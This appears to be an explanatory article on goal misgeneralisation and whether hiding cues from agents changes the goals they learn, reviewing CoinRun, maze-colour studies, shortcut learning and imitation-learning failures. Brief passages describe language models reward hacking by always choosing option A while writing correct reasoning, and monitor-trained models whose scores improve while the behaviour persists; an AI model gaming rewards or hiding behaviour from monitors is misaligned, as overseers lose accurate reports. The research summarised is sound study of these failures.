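# Whether restricting what an agent perceives restricts the goals it learns

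## Perceiving a cue, relying on it and pursuing a goal

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a video-game screen or a passage of text, into an output or an action. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, until its outputs score well on a measure the developers chose. The score usually does not depend on which features of the input the model used, and models often come to rely on features that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from earlier work, including a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler.

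Developers sometimes try to prevent this by restricting what a model can see or use. They hide the ruler, penalize sensitivity to it, pass the observations through a narrower channel, or let training change only some of the parameters. They hope that a model cut off from the wrong feature will learn what they wanted. But the model could still do the same thing using a different feature, or the restriction could change only an analysis tool's description of the model.

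A *cue* is a feature of the input that a model could use to choose its output or action. The *intended feature* is the one the designers want the model to act on, here the lesion. A *shortcut* is a cue, like the ruler, that predicts success in training but stops doing so when conditions change. A *proxy* is another cue that carries much of the same information as a restricted one. For example, if the rulers are cropped out, the lighting in clinics that use rulers might be nearly as predictive.

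Three different claims about a cue are easy to confuse. A cue is *available* if the input carries it and the model's internal activity registers it. *Reliance* is a stronger claim, that changing that cue alone changes what the model does. Neither claim establishes that an agent pursues what the cue marks. A driver, for example, relies on lane markings all the way home, but the driver's goal is to get home. A *pursued goal* is the outcome an agent competently brings about across situations, and the evidence for it is what the agent chooses when candidate goals require different actions.

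This definition is based on behaviour and does not require the goal to be explicitly represented inside the network. Shah and colleagues likewise attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. Behaviour in unfamiliar settings can be consistent enough to support such an attribution. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that maze agents choose between unfamiliar pairs of objects fairly consistently.

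### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin at the far right. A program generates endless new levels, so memorising a route does not help. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game for what has become the standard example of an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right. Then they generated new levels and put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach.

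The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only when they happened to bump into it. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. The retained skill distinguishes it from ordinary failure, in which an agent gets stuck or flails. Moving the coin is also a *cue-conflict test*, where cues that agreed in training point to different answers or places.

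The rates need some care, because a coin in a random place often lies on the way to the right-hand wall. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds respectable. A baseline that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and Armstrong and colleagues also observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. For comparison, an agent that they trained further on the new levels, using a reward it had inferred for getting the coin, reached 71.70%. So the standard agent sits near the bottom of a rather narrow range. (Koch and colleagues scored their agents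 differently, by how often they missed the coin and reached the end, so the two sets of figures do not line up.)

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and added a control in which the coin was invisible. The agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost exactly the same reward as before, which is hard to explain if the sight of the coin was guiding its behavior.

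### Available, relied on, pursued

The network may still have detected the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun and found an internal feature that responds to coins. The network has two outputs: a policy, which selects the next action, and a value estimate, which predicts the chance of finishing the level. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin next to a wall. Yet on levels where the coin has been moved, the same network runs past it like the others. The coin apparently could affect the value estimate, but the agent's actions showed no pursuit of it.

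Koch and colleagues' agents differed even in this respect. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate, which was high near the end of the level and lower elsewhere. Whether the model relies on the coin therefore depends on which model and which output one means.

Buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards, are the opposite case, because the agent relies heavily on seeing them but does not seek them. The agent of Hilton and colleagues failed 0.37% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, and 32.20% when they made the buzzsaws invisible. They also tried to blind the agent to visible buzzsaws by editing the weights attached to the feature that detected them. This raised the failure rate to 12.76%, with no measurable loss of other abilities, but the researchers could not make the agent much more than half-blind to buzzsaws without damaging something else. The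 network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so removing one internal feature may not fully remove a cue.

Even "reach the end of the level" describes the CoinRun agent's goal too loosely. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest when the agent stood just before the wall, so an agent guided by that estimate should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. "Move right" fits this behaviour better than "reach the wall", which had looked like the obvious shortcut. There may therefore be no object on the screen to hide from the agent. If it is disposed to move right whenever the way is clear, it would probably keep doing so with the wall masked.

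Changing the training data did change the goal. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and the more often it moved, the less often the agents ran to the end without it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in just the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins anywhere. These agents could see as much as before, including the right-hand end. The difference was that going there no longer always earned a reward.

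### Why the reward leaves the goal open

In the original levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so no amount of reward data from those levels can favour one over the other. Nothing is wrong with the reward itself. Shah and colleagues give a small example in which one can check this by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and stops most of all. On two occasions she picks a non-stop night flight over two flights with a stop. Writing the weights as *c*, *s* and *n*, her choices require only that

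3*c* ≥ *s*,  *n* ≥ *c* + *s*,  and  *c* + *n* ≥ *s*.

Her true weights satisfy these conditions. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also satisfy them, but describe someone who likes expensive flights at night. Alice never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so the data don't show her preference on price. Hiding the price from the assistant would stop it from seeking out expensive flights, but would also prevent it from ever learning that she prefers cheap ones.

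The problem can arise even when two goals do not agree perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a rival goal is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the rival loses more than an amount *C* of intended reward. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if α ≤ ε, such a policy can still pursue the rival goal perfectly in deployment. A policy that follows the rival everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed ε. If a fraction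 β of deployment levels are distinguishing, its average loss there exceeds β*C*.

The theorem shows that the bad policy can exist, but not that training will find it. The CoinRun results are more encouraging about training, since moving the coin in a small share of levels did change what the agents pursued. The proof suggests a remedy, which is to repeatedly seek out the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an ideal version of this procedure rules out the failure, and that practical versions reduce it without always eliminating it. The procedure works only if developers can generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, and if the reward is correct in those levels.

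When the reward does not determine which goal an agent learns, the agent's inductive bias (its tendency to find some solutions before others) does. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent learned to "move right" because this is such a simple pattern of action. They also expect training to favour rival goals that offer more frequent feedback or are easier to predict than the true reward.

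Language models can show the same ambiguity. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned arithmetic word problems into four-option questions, always put the correct answer at option A, and trained models by reinforcement learning to choose correctly. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, compared with about 67% for the same model trained on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size did not guarantee this, since the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

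Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate of such cases was 19% when measured by checking the reasoning for the correct number, and 66% when judged by a second model. By either measure, the model often wrote the correct answer but did not rely on it for its final choice. It is less clear whether "choose A" should be called a goal. A single multiple-choice answer gives a model little opportunity to show that it will bring about an outcome by different routes, as the CoinRun agent does when it navigates unfamiliar levels, so reliance on a shortcut is the safer description.

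### Where a restriction can act

Developers can intervene at several points between the observation and the action. The simplest option is to delete or mask the cue in the input before the model receives it. They can also intervene on the representation, which is the pattern of internal activity that the network computes from the input. An *information bottleneck* is a training objective that limits how many bits about the input this representation may carry, in the hope that the model drops details irrelevant to the task.

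A restriction can also act on an explanation of the model's output, such as a *saliency map*. This is a picture of which parts of an input most affect the output, by some chosen measure. One common measure is the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. An *explanation penalty* is a term added to the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that raises the loss when the saliency map marks forbidden regions, though the model still receives those regions as input.

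Many networks also compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step, and developers can push those weights away from a cue. Finally, developers can train only some of the parameters and freeze the rest. This alone does not prevent a model from learning a shortcut. Mishra and colleagues trained only small added components, and many of their models still learned to choose A.

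Developers can also use the same kinds of evidence in a *monitor*, a tool that checks a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity for unwanted behaviour. If they use the monitor's results to train the model, the results may improve while the behaviour stays the same.

### The hope and its rival

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argue in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, forcing the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line too. They tested this on tiny colour images that two rules classified equally well, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. Models learned the corner rule every time under ordinary training, but learned the top-row rule when training penalised input gradients in the corners.

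The model's behaviour changed, not just the explanation of it. But it changed because the model came to use another cue that predicted the labels, so whether the change counts as success depends on which cue is left. The toy images contained only two such cues, and a model barred from using either did no better than guessing. Realistic inputs contain many more, and the designers will not have listed them all.

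In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) document a bad substitution in a language model. Reward models, which score answers during training, tend to favour long answers, so the researchers added a penalty on length. The answers became shorter, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects occurred in the same training without the penalty. The penalty restricted what earned reward, not what the model could perceive, so the case is an analogy for masked inputs and not a direct test of them. A more general difficulty is that scores on a fixed set of audit examples can be identical whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, as Lamparth and colleagues prove. Telling the two apart requires examining what the retrained model produces and measuring features that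 nobody had targeted.

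## Measuring what an agent pursues before and after a restriction

Developers can tell whether a restriction changed an agent's goal only if they know what the agent pursued beforehand. Training performance cannot show this, so they need to run a cue-conflict test before and after the restriction and count the outcomes in a way that distinguishes a new goal from a loss of skill.

### Building the test

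In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) train image classifiers on objects whose size, shape and colour always indicate the same class. If small objects belong to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3, a small blue triangle never appears in training, so the class the model later gives it shows which cue the model follows. To score each cue, the researchers test the model on every combination of size, shape and colour and count how often its answer matches the class indicated by that cue. With three classes, a model that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same class in a third of the combinations.

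Scimeca and colleagues found that three different kinds of network scored near 100% for colour on simple coloured shapes. When the researchers left colour out of the predictive cues, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but these cues together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy when all the cues agreed. The networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. Low scores on every listed cue therefore suggest that the list is incomplete.

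If an agent moves around, each candidate goal should also take similar effort to reach, or the agent's choices may only reflect convenience. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigates a grid with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which passes a key that opens nothing. A model indifferent to keys should take each path about half the time. The paper also reports a model picking up a useless key in 17% of runs, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often an indifferent model would cross that square anyway.

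The test must also detect lost competence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a formal criterion. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under a mix of goal-seeking agents than under a mix of arbitrary policies. In a small grid, they calculated a probability above 0.999 that a path leading straight to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Scoring the same behaviour under both goals, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, takes less computation. An agent that earns little intended reward but a lot of the rival reward is still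 competent, while one that earns little of either may be incompetent.

Reporting only the ratio between two choices hides how often the agent made each one. In the best-known image test, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), each picture combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. A restriction that only made a model worse at recognising textures would raise its shape score. The two cues were also not equally visible. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks (a standard design for processing images) answer with any label they knew, the networks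 named the shape in 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%.

A cue can also prevail in a conflict test even when the model performs well without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Suppression measures reliance as defined earlier, while a conflict test measures which cue prevails, so it makes sense to run both.

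### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. The line could be anywhere, so unlike in CoinRun, no direction or location predicted reward, but the line's colour and shape both did. The researchers then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each in a random place.

The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89% of runs (*n* = 102), excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so this agent's preference is clear. The preference counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things.

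If they did, hiding colour would be the obvious restriction. But "the agent pursues yellow things" is only one explanation of the 89%.

### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the original test. The game draws its mazes at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 × 64. The shrinking made line objects vanish about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, so in many tests the agent could see the gem but not the line. The yellow line and yellow gem were also slightly different shades.

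They built a 5 × 5 maze with pure colours, objects that stayed visible at the agent's resolution, and no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. When they made one object invisible, agents still stepped on it about 20% of the time on the way to the other. An agent that fully prefers one object would therefore be expected to reach it first in only about 80% of mazes, so they count that rate as a full preference.

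The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, although several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it to the gem. When it was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

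Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. A green line does not show up in the red channel, so an agent that uses only that channel can detect only the yellow gem. Agents that use the green channel can detect both objects, and the researchers suggest that these were the agents that went for the green line.

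By the same logic, agents using the red channel should have pursued the red line, but few did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures were responsible, because their colours are not evenly spread across the channels. When they trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Grey backgrounds, against which every line shows up in all three channels, removed the difference, though more agents lost competence.

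The black-background agents were also given a choice between a green line and a red line. They split roughly evenly, and many were indifferent. An agent's preference between the lines partly predicted whether it would take the yellow gem over the red line (*R*² = 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second). Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

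The channel account does not explain some results. Agents trained on a red line against black could detect it through only one channel, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, even though the gem matched the training colour exactly.

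The network may not use "colour" as its unit, which matters to anyone planning a restriction. Deleting the red channel would presumably stop some of these agents from perceiving their goal and hardly affect others, even though they all had the same training and performed equally well in it. Testing a single agent is therefore weak evidence of what the training procedure produces.

### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

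Brown and Young tested many more pairs of objects and used agents with different training histories. Their agents see an 8 × 8 maze at 128 × 128 pixels and earn a reward for reaching one kind of object, with a small penalty for each step. There are twelve kinds, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of them then trained on a second object, which added 96 two-stage agents and brought the total in the main analysis to 108.

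For testing, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair. For each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarised the results with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If objects A and B have scores *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability of choosing A is

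1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. "Neither" competes as if it were another object, with its score set to zero. An object with a positive score is thus one that the agent reaches more often than it runs out of time, which keeps competence in view where a simple ratio would hide it.

A single score per object can describe an agent only if its choices are reasonably consistent. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases, averaged over a larger set of nearly 300 agents that also included some trained with distracting objects. Training had not required this consistency of the 108 agents in the main analysis, because they never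 had to choose between two objects during training.

Shape generally attracted agents more than colour did. After training on a red cross, an agent strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, attracted agents least of all.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first partly blocked learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. The averages across many agents support both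 effects, but each training sequence was run with only one random seed, so the individual cases could partly reflect chance.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden, or latent, numbers and simulates how training would change them.

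The model describes each object by a list *φ* of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The ten latent numbers form a list *w*, and a matrix *S*, shared by all agents, converts them into a value for each feature. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, or *v* = *φ* · *Sw*. With one object in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

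*p* = exp(*v*) / (1 + exp(*v*)).

With two objects *a* and *b*, the probability that the agent reaches *a* first is exp(*v*<sub>a</sub>) / (1 + exp(*v*<sub>a</sub>) + exp(*v*<sub>b</sub>)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate training on a goal, the model repeatedly adjusts *w* in the direction that most increases

*J* = *p* + *τh*(*p*),  where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

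The first term favours reaching the goal. The second, an entropy term, is largest when *p* is one half, so it stops *p* from reaching 1. The two balance when *v* = 1/*τ*. The fitted *τ* is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. A second stage of training starts from the final *w* of the first.

Training on goal *g* also changes the value of any other object *x*. If the stage runs until the two terms balance, the change is

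Δ*v*<sub>x</sub> = (1/*τ* − *v*<sub>g</sub>) × *K*(*x*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*),  where *K*(*x*, *g*) = *φ*<sub>x</sub> · *SS*<sup>T</sup>*φ*<sub>g</sub>.

*K* measures how similar the two objects are for the purposes of learning. The bracketed term is the shortfall, or how far the goal's value is below its target when the stage begins. The shortfall explains blocking, because if earlier training has already made a goal attractive for being red, the shortfall is small and the goal's other features gain little.

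We can use the fitted matrix to work through the case of the red diamond and the red cross. For simplicity, the figures below start all values at zero, but the fitted model starts with a slight bias against pursuing anything.

| Value of | Trained on red cross only | Trained on red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| cross shape | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| diamond shape | −0.05 | 0.60 |
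| red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The two agents are equally good at their latest task, reaching red crosses, so telling them apart takes a different test, such as a choice between a blue cross and a red diamond. Among episodes in which the agent reaches one of these, the model predicts that the first agent picks the blue cross 62% of the time and the second only 20%. The second agent should even slightly prefer the red diamond to the red cross it has just trained on, because its second stage contained no diamonds and so nothing reduced its preference for them.

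Brown and Young measured the model's error by how far its predicted choice frequencies diverged from the observed ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting that all outcomes are equally likely and 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's choices. A version fitted only to one-stage agents still predicted two-stage agents well. A version that used only the last stage did much worse (0.204), but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model (0.153). So an agent's history matters a good deal, but the order of events explains only a small part of the overall variation.

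### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues' agent and Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers followed colour, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. Resolution probably explains part of this difference. In the largest of the original mazes, an object still visible after the shrinking covered only one to four pixels, too few to show much shape. Brown and Young draw each object in a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

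The yellow gem and the red line were also unevenly matched in colour, because yellow occupies two colour channels and red only one. Brown and Young's mazes use red, green and blue, which occupy one channel each.

The result also depends on which shapes and colours the researchers included. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength of each feature is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red and blue are both stronger than the diamond. The preference for shape over colour is an average over this set, and a set with more diamonds and fewer crosses might have reversed it.

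Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, citing *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) among others. But that paper also found that a convolutional network needed fewer examples to learn to group objects by colour than by shape, because it only has to find a single pixel of the right colour. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks with and without convolutions favoured colour. The type of network alone therefore does not determine the preference, so developers have to test their own agents, on the images those agents receive, to learn which cue they follow.

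### Goals that form before the restriction

Early goals persist, which suggests that a restriction applied late in training may come after the unwanted goal has formed. This is an inference from Brown and Young's results, since they did not restrict what their agents could see. In the worked example, the second stage barely changed the value of the diamond shape, from 0.63 to 0.60. Hiding a cue late in training could similarly preserve the agent's attraction to it, because the agent can no longer learn that the cue earns nothing. The agent could then pursue the cue again if it reappears in deployment.

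Showing the agent the unwanted object without giving a reward for reaching it may work better. In the latent model, an unrewarded object in the maze adds a term that lowers the value of its features. How often the agent needs to see such cases varies by task. With ordinary training, agents in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze tasks learned the intended goal only when about 10% of levels separated it from the rival goal. In a third task, about 1% of levels was enough.

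Evidence from language models suggests that the effect of later training depends on its type as well as its timing. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They trained eleven copies of the open model Llama 3.1-8B to give answers ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each copy further on various mixtures of the two. When the mixture was roughly balanced, a second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, brought every copy back to an even split. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, left the copies close to where they had started when the mixture was balanced. Under some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture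 restored an even split in certain copies.

*Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that values learned in supervised fine-tuning mostly survived preference training on widely used datasets, though training on pairs of answers that expressed sharply different values could override them. Both papers measure expressed opinions without restricting what a model perceives, so they support the general point about history more than any specific claim about hidden cues.

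### A protocol, with an invented example

These experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. List the cues that accompany the intended feature in training, including location and individual colour channels. Check that each is visible in the input the agent receives.
2. Build test levels where two cues lead to different objects, both in random places and about equally easy to reach.
3. Measure how an agent moving at random performs, and how often a trained agent hits an invisible object by accident.
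4. Test several agents with different random seeds. Count how often each reaches the intended object, the rival object or neither, and how long it takes.
5. Apply the restriction and repeat the test on the same levels. If the agent can still take in the hidden cue, test it with the cue restored as well.
6. Test conflicts involving cues that the restriction did not target.

Suppose developers want an agent to seek lines and have trained it on yellow ones. They try to remove its interest in colour by converting its images to grey. The counts below are invented. Each row covers 1,000 mazes, and an agent hits an invisible object by accident in about 200 of them.

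| Agent and test | Line | Gem | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, red line and yellow gem in colour | 190 | 790 | 20 |
| Original agent, grey images | 170 | 210 | 620 |
| New agent trained on grey images, line and gem equally bright | 780 | 200 | 20 |
| New agent, gem brighter than line | 210 | 770 | 20 |

Converting the images to grey for the original agent raises the line's share of successful choices from 19% to 45%. But the agent reaches slightly fewer lines than before and usually reaches nothing, so it has lost competence without gaining a new goal. The new agent is competent and appears to seek lines, reaching the gem no more often than it would by accident. The last row shows that it seeks lines only when it cannot choose by brightness. Yellow converts to a lighter grey than red, so in a grey version of the original test this agent would probably still go to the yellow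 gem.

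## Removing a cue from what the agent sees

Masking a cue in both training and deployment guarantees that the agent can't respond to the cue itself, but the agent can still respond to proxies for it. In the invented example above, making the images grey removed colour, but the agent used brightness in its place.

### What a mask guarantees

A trained policy is a function that takes an input, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns an action. If a cue appears nowhere in the input, changing the cue alone does not change the input or the action. The policy therefore cannot rely on the cue, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains.

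"The input" here means everything the policy receives, including past observations. Many agents receive several recent frames or keep a memory of earlier ones, so blacking out a traffic light in the current frame does not mask it if the previous frame still shows it.

A stronger requirement would be that the action reveals nothing about the cue. Write *C* for the cue, *M* for the masked input and *A* for the action. The action depends on the cue only through *M*, so

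*I*(*A*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *C*),

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the masked input reveals nothing about the cue, neither does the action. But if *M* contains a proxy, the right-hand side is greater than zero, and the policy may act much as it would have with the cue in view.

### A worked example with three cues

Suppose a model has to sort images into two equally common classes. In training, a shortcut always matches the label, a noisy copy of the shortcut matches it 95% of the time, and the intended feature matches it 90% of the time. The copy's errors are independent of the intended feature's errors. At test time, the shortcut is random, but the copy still agrees with the shortcut 95% of the time and the intended feature still matches the label 90% of the time.

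The copy and the intended feature disagree in 14% of training cases (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), and the copy is right in 9.5 of those 14 percentage points. If developers mask only the shortcut, a model that maximises training accuracy therefore follows the copy whenever the two disagree.

| Masked | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 50% |
| Shortcut | 95% | 50% |
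| Shortcut and copy | 90% | 90% |

Each mask lowers training accuracy. A developer who compared the three models on fresh data from the same source as the training data would choose the unmasked one.

Masking every proxy that is more reliable than the intended feature may not be enough either. Suppose three weaker copies replace the single one, each agreeing with the shortcut 85% of the time, again with independent errors. Each is less reliable than the intended feature, but a model that combines the evidence optimally will predict against the intended feature when all three copies disagree with it. The model's accuracy is 95.8% in training and 65.3% at test. Real inputs such as X-rays can contain many such weak proxies.

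Masking can also help a good deal by removing an easy solution that does not generalise. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, built small systems that work through a chain of arithmetic steps in four successive calls to one language model, with each call passing learned vectors to the next. Each call could read only its own step in the masked systems, and all the steps in the others. On unseen combinations of three familiar operations, the masked systems had a median accuracy of 100%, while the others had medians of 8% and 14% (chance is about 6%).

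The reason for the difference is unclear. When Marincat replaced the other steps with irrelevant text instead of blocking them, seven of twelve systems generalised fully and four failed to learn the combinations. This did not settle which aspect of masking mattered. Marincat also saw results earlier than the preregistered protocol allowed. The difference is probably too large for this to explain, but the task is narrow.

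### When more information makes an imitator worse

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict an expert's actions from the expert's observations. For example, a model might learn to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the expert brakes. The model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. But when the model drives the car itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model doesn't brake because the light is off.

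De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use this example to introduce the problem of causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A clone with the dashboard masked would drive better, because it would have to learn from the pedestrians and cars ahead. They deliberately produced this confusion in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In the Atari game Pong, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Clones that could see the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better than clones that could not, but scored worse when they played.

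A driving policy can learn to rely on a misleading cue that is already in its data, without researchers adding one. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained driving policies in a simulator based on the game Grand Theft Auto V, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The policy with the record had a lower prediction error on held-out data (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But the policy without it drove nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions (3.38 against 6.49), although these counts varied widely.

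### Policies that copy their last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many such failures to one proxy, the driver's previous action. A network that sees two successive frames can infer this action without being given it. Drivers mostly repeat what they just did, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. When a car waits at a red light and then sets off, a policy that always repeats its last action is wrong only at the step where the driver starts, but on the road it would never start. Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*.

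They looked for it in six simulated robots, giving the clones joint positions but not velocities. They then tried to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error for the clones was about an eighth of the error for the expert. Some clones of another robot, the Half-Cheetah, never started moving.

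The obvious mask is to give the policy only the current frame. The policy can then no longer recover the previous action, but it also loses the robot's velocity, which it needs. Single-frame clones of the Half-Cheetah earned a reward of −38, compared with 820 for clones that saw two frames and 1,336 for the expert. In five of the six tasks, clones did better with the history than without it, despite the copying. This is the reverse of the driving result. How much a mask hurts performance depends on how much useful information it hides, so a developer has to measure the effect for each task.

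### Choosing what to hide

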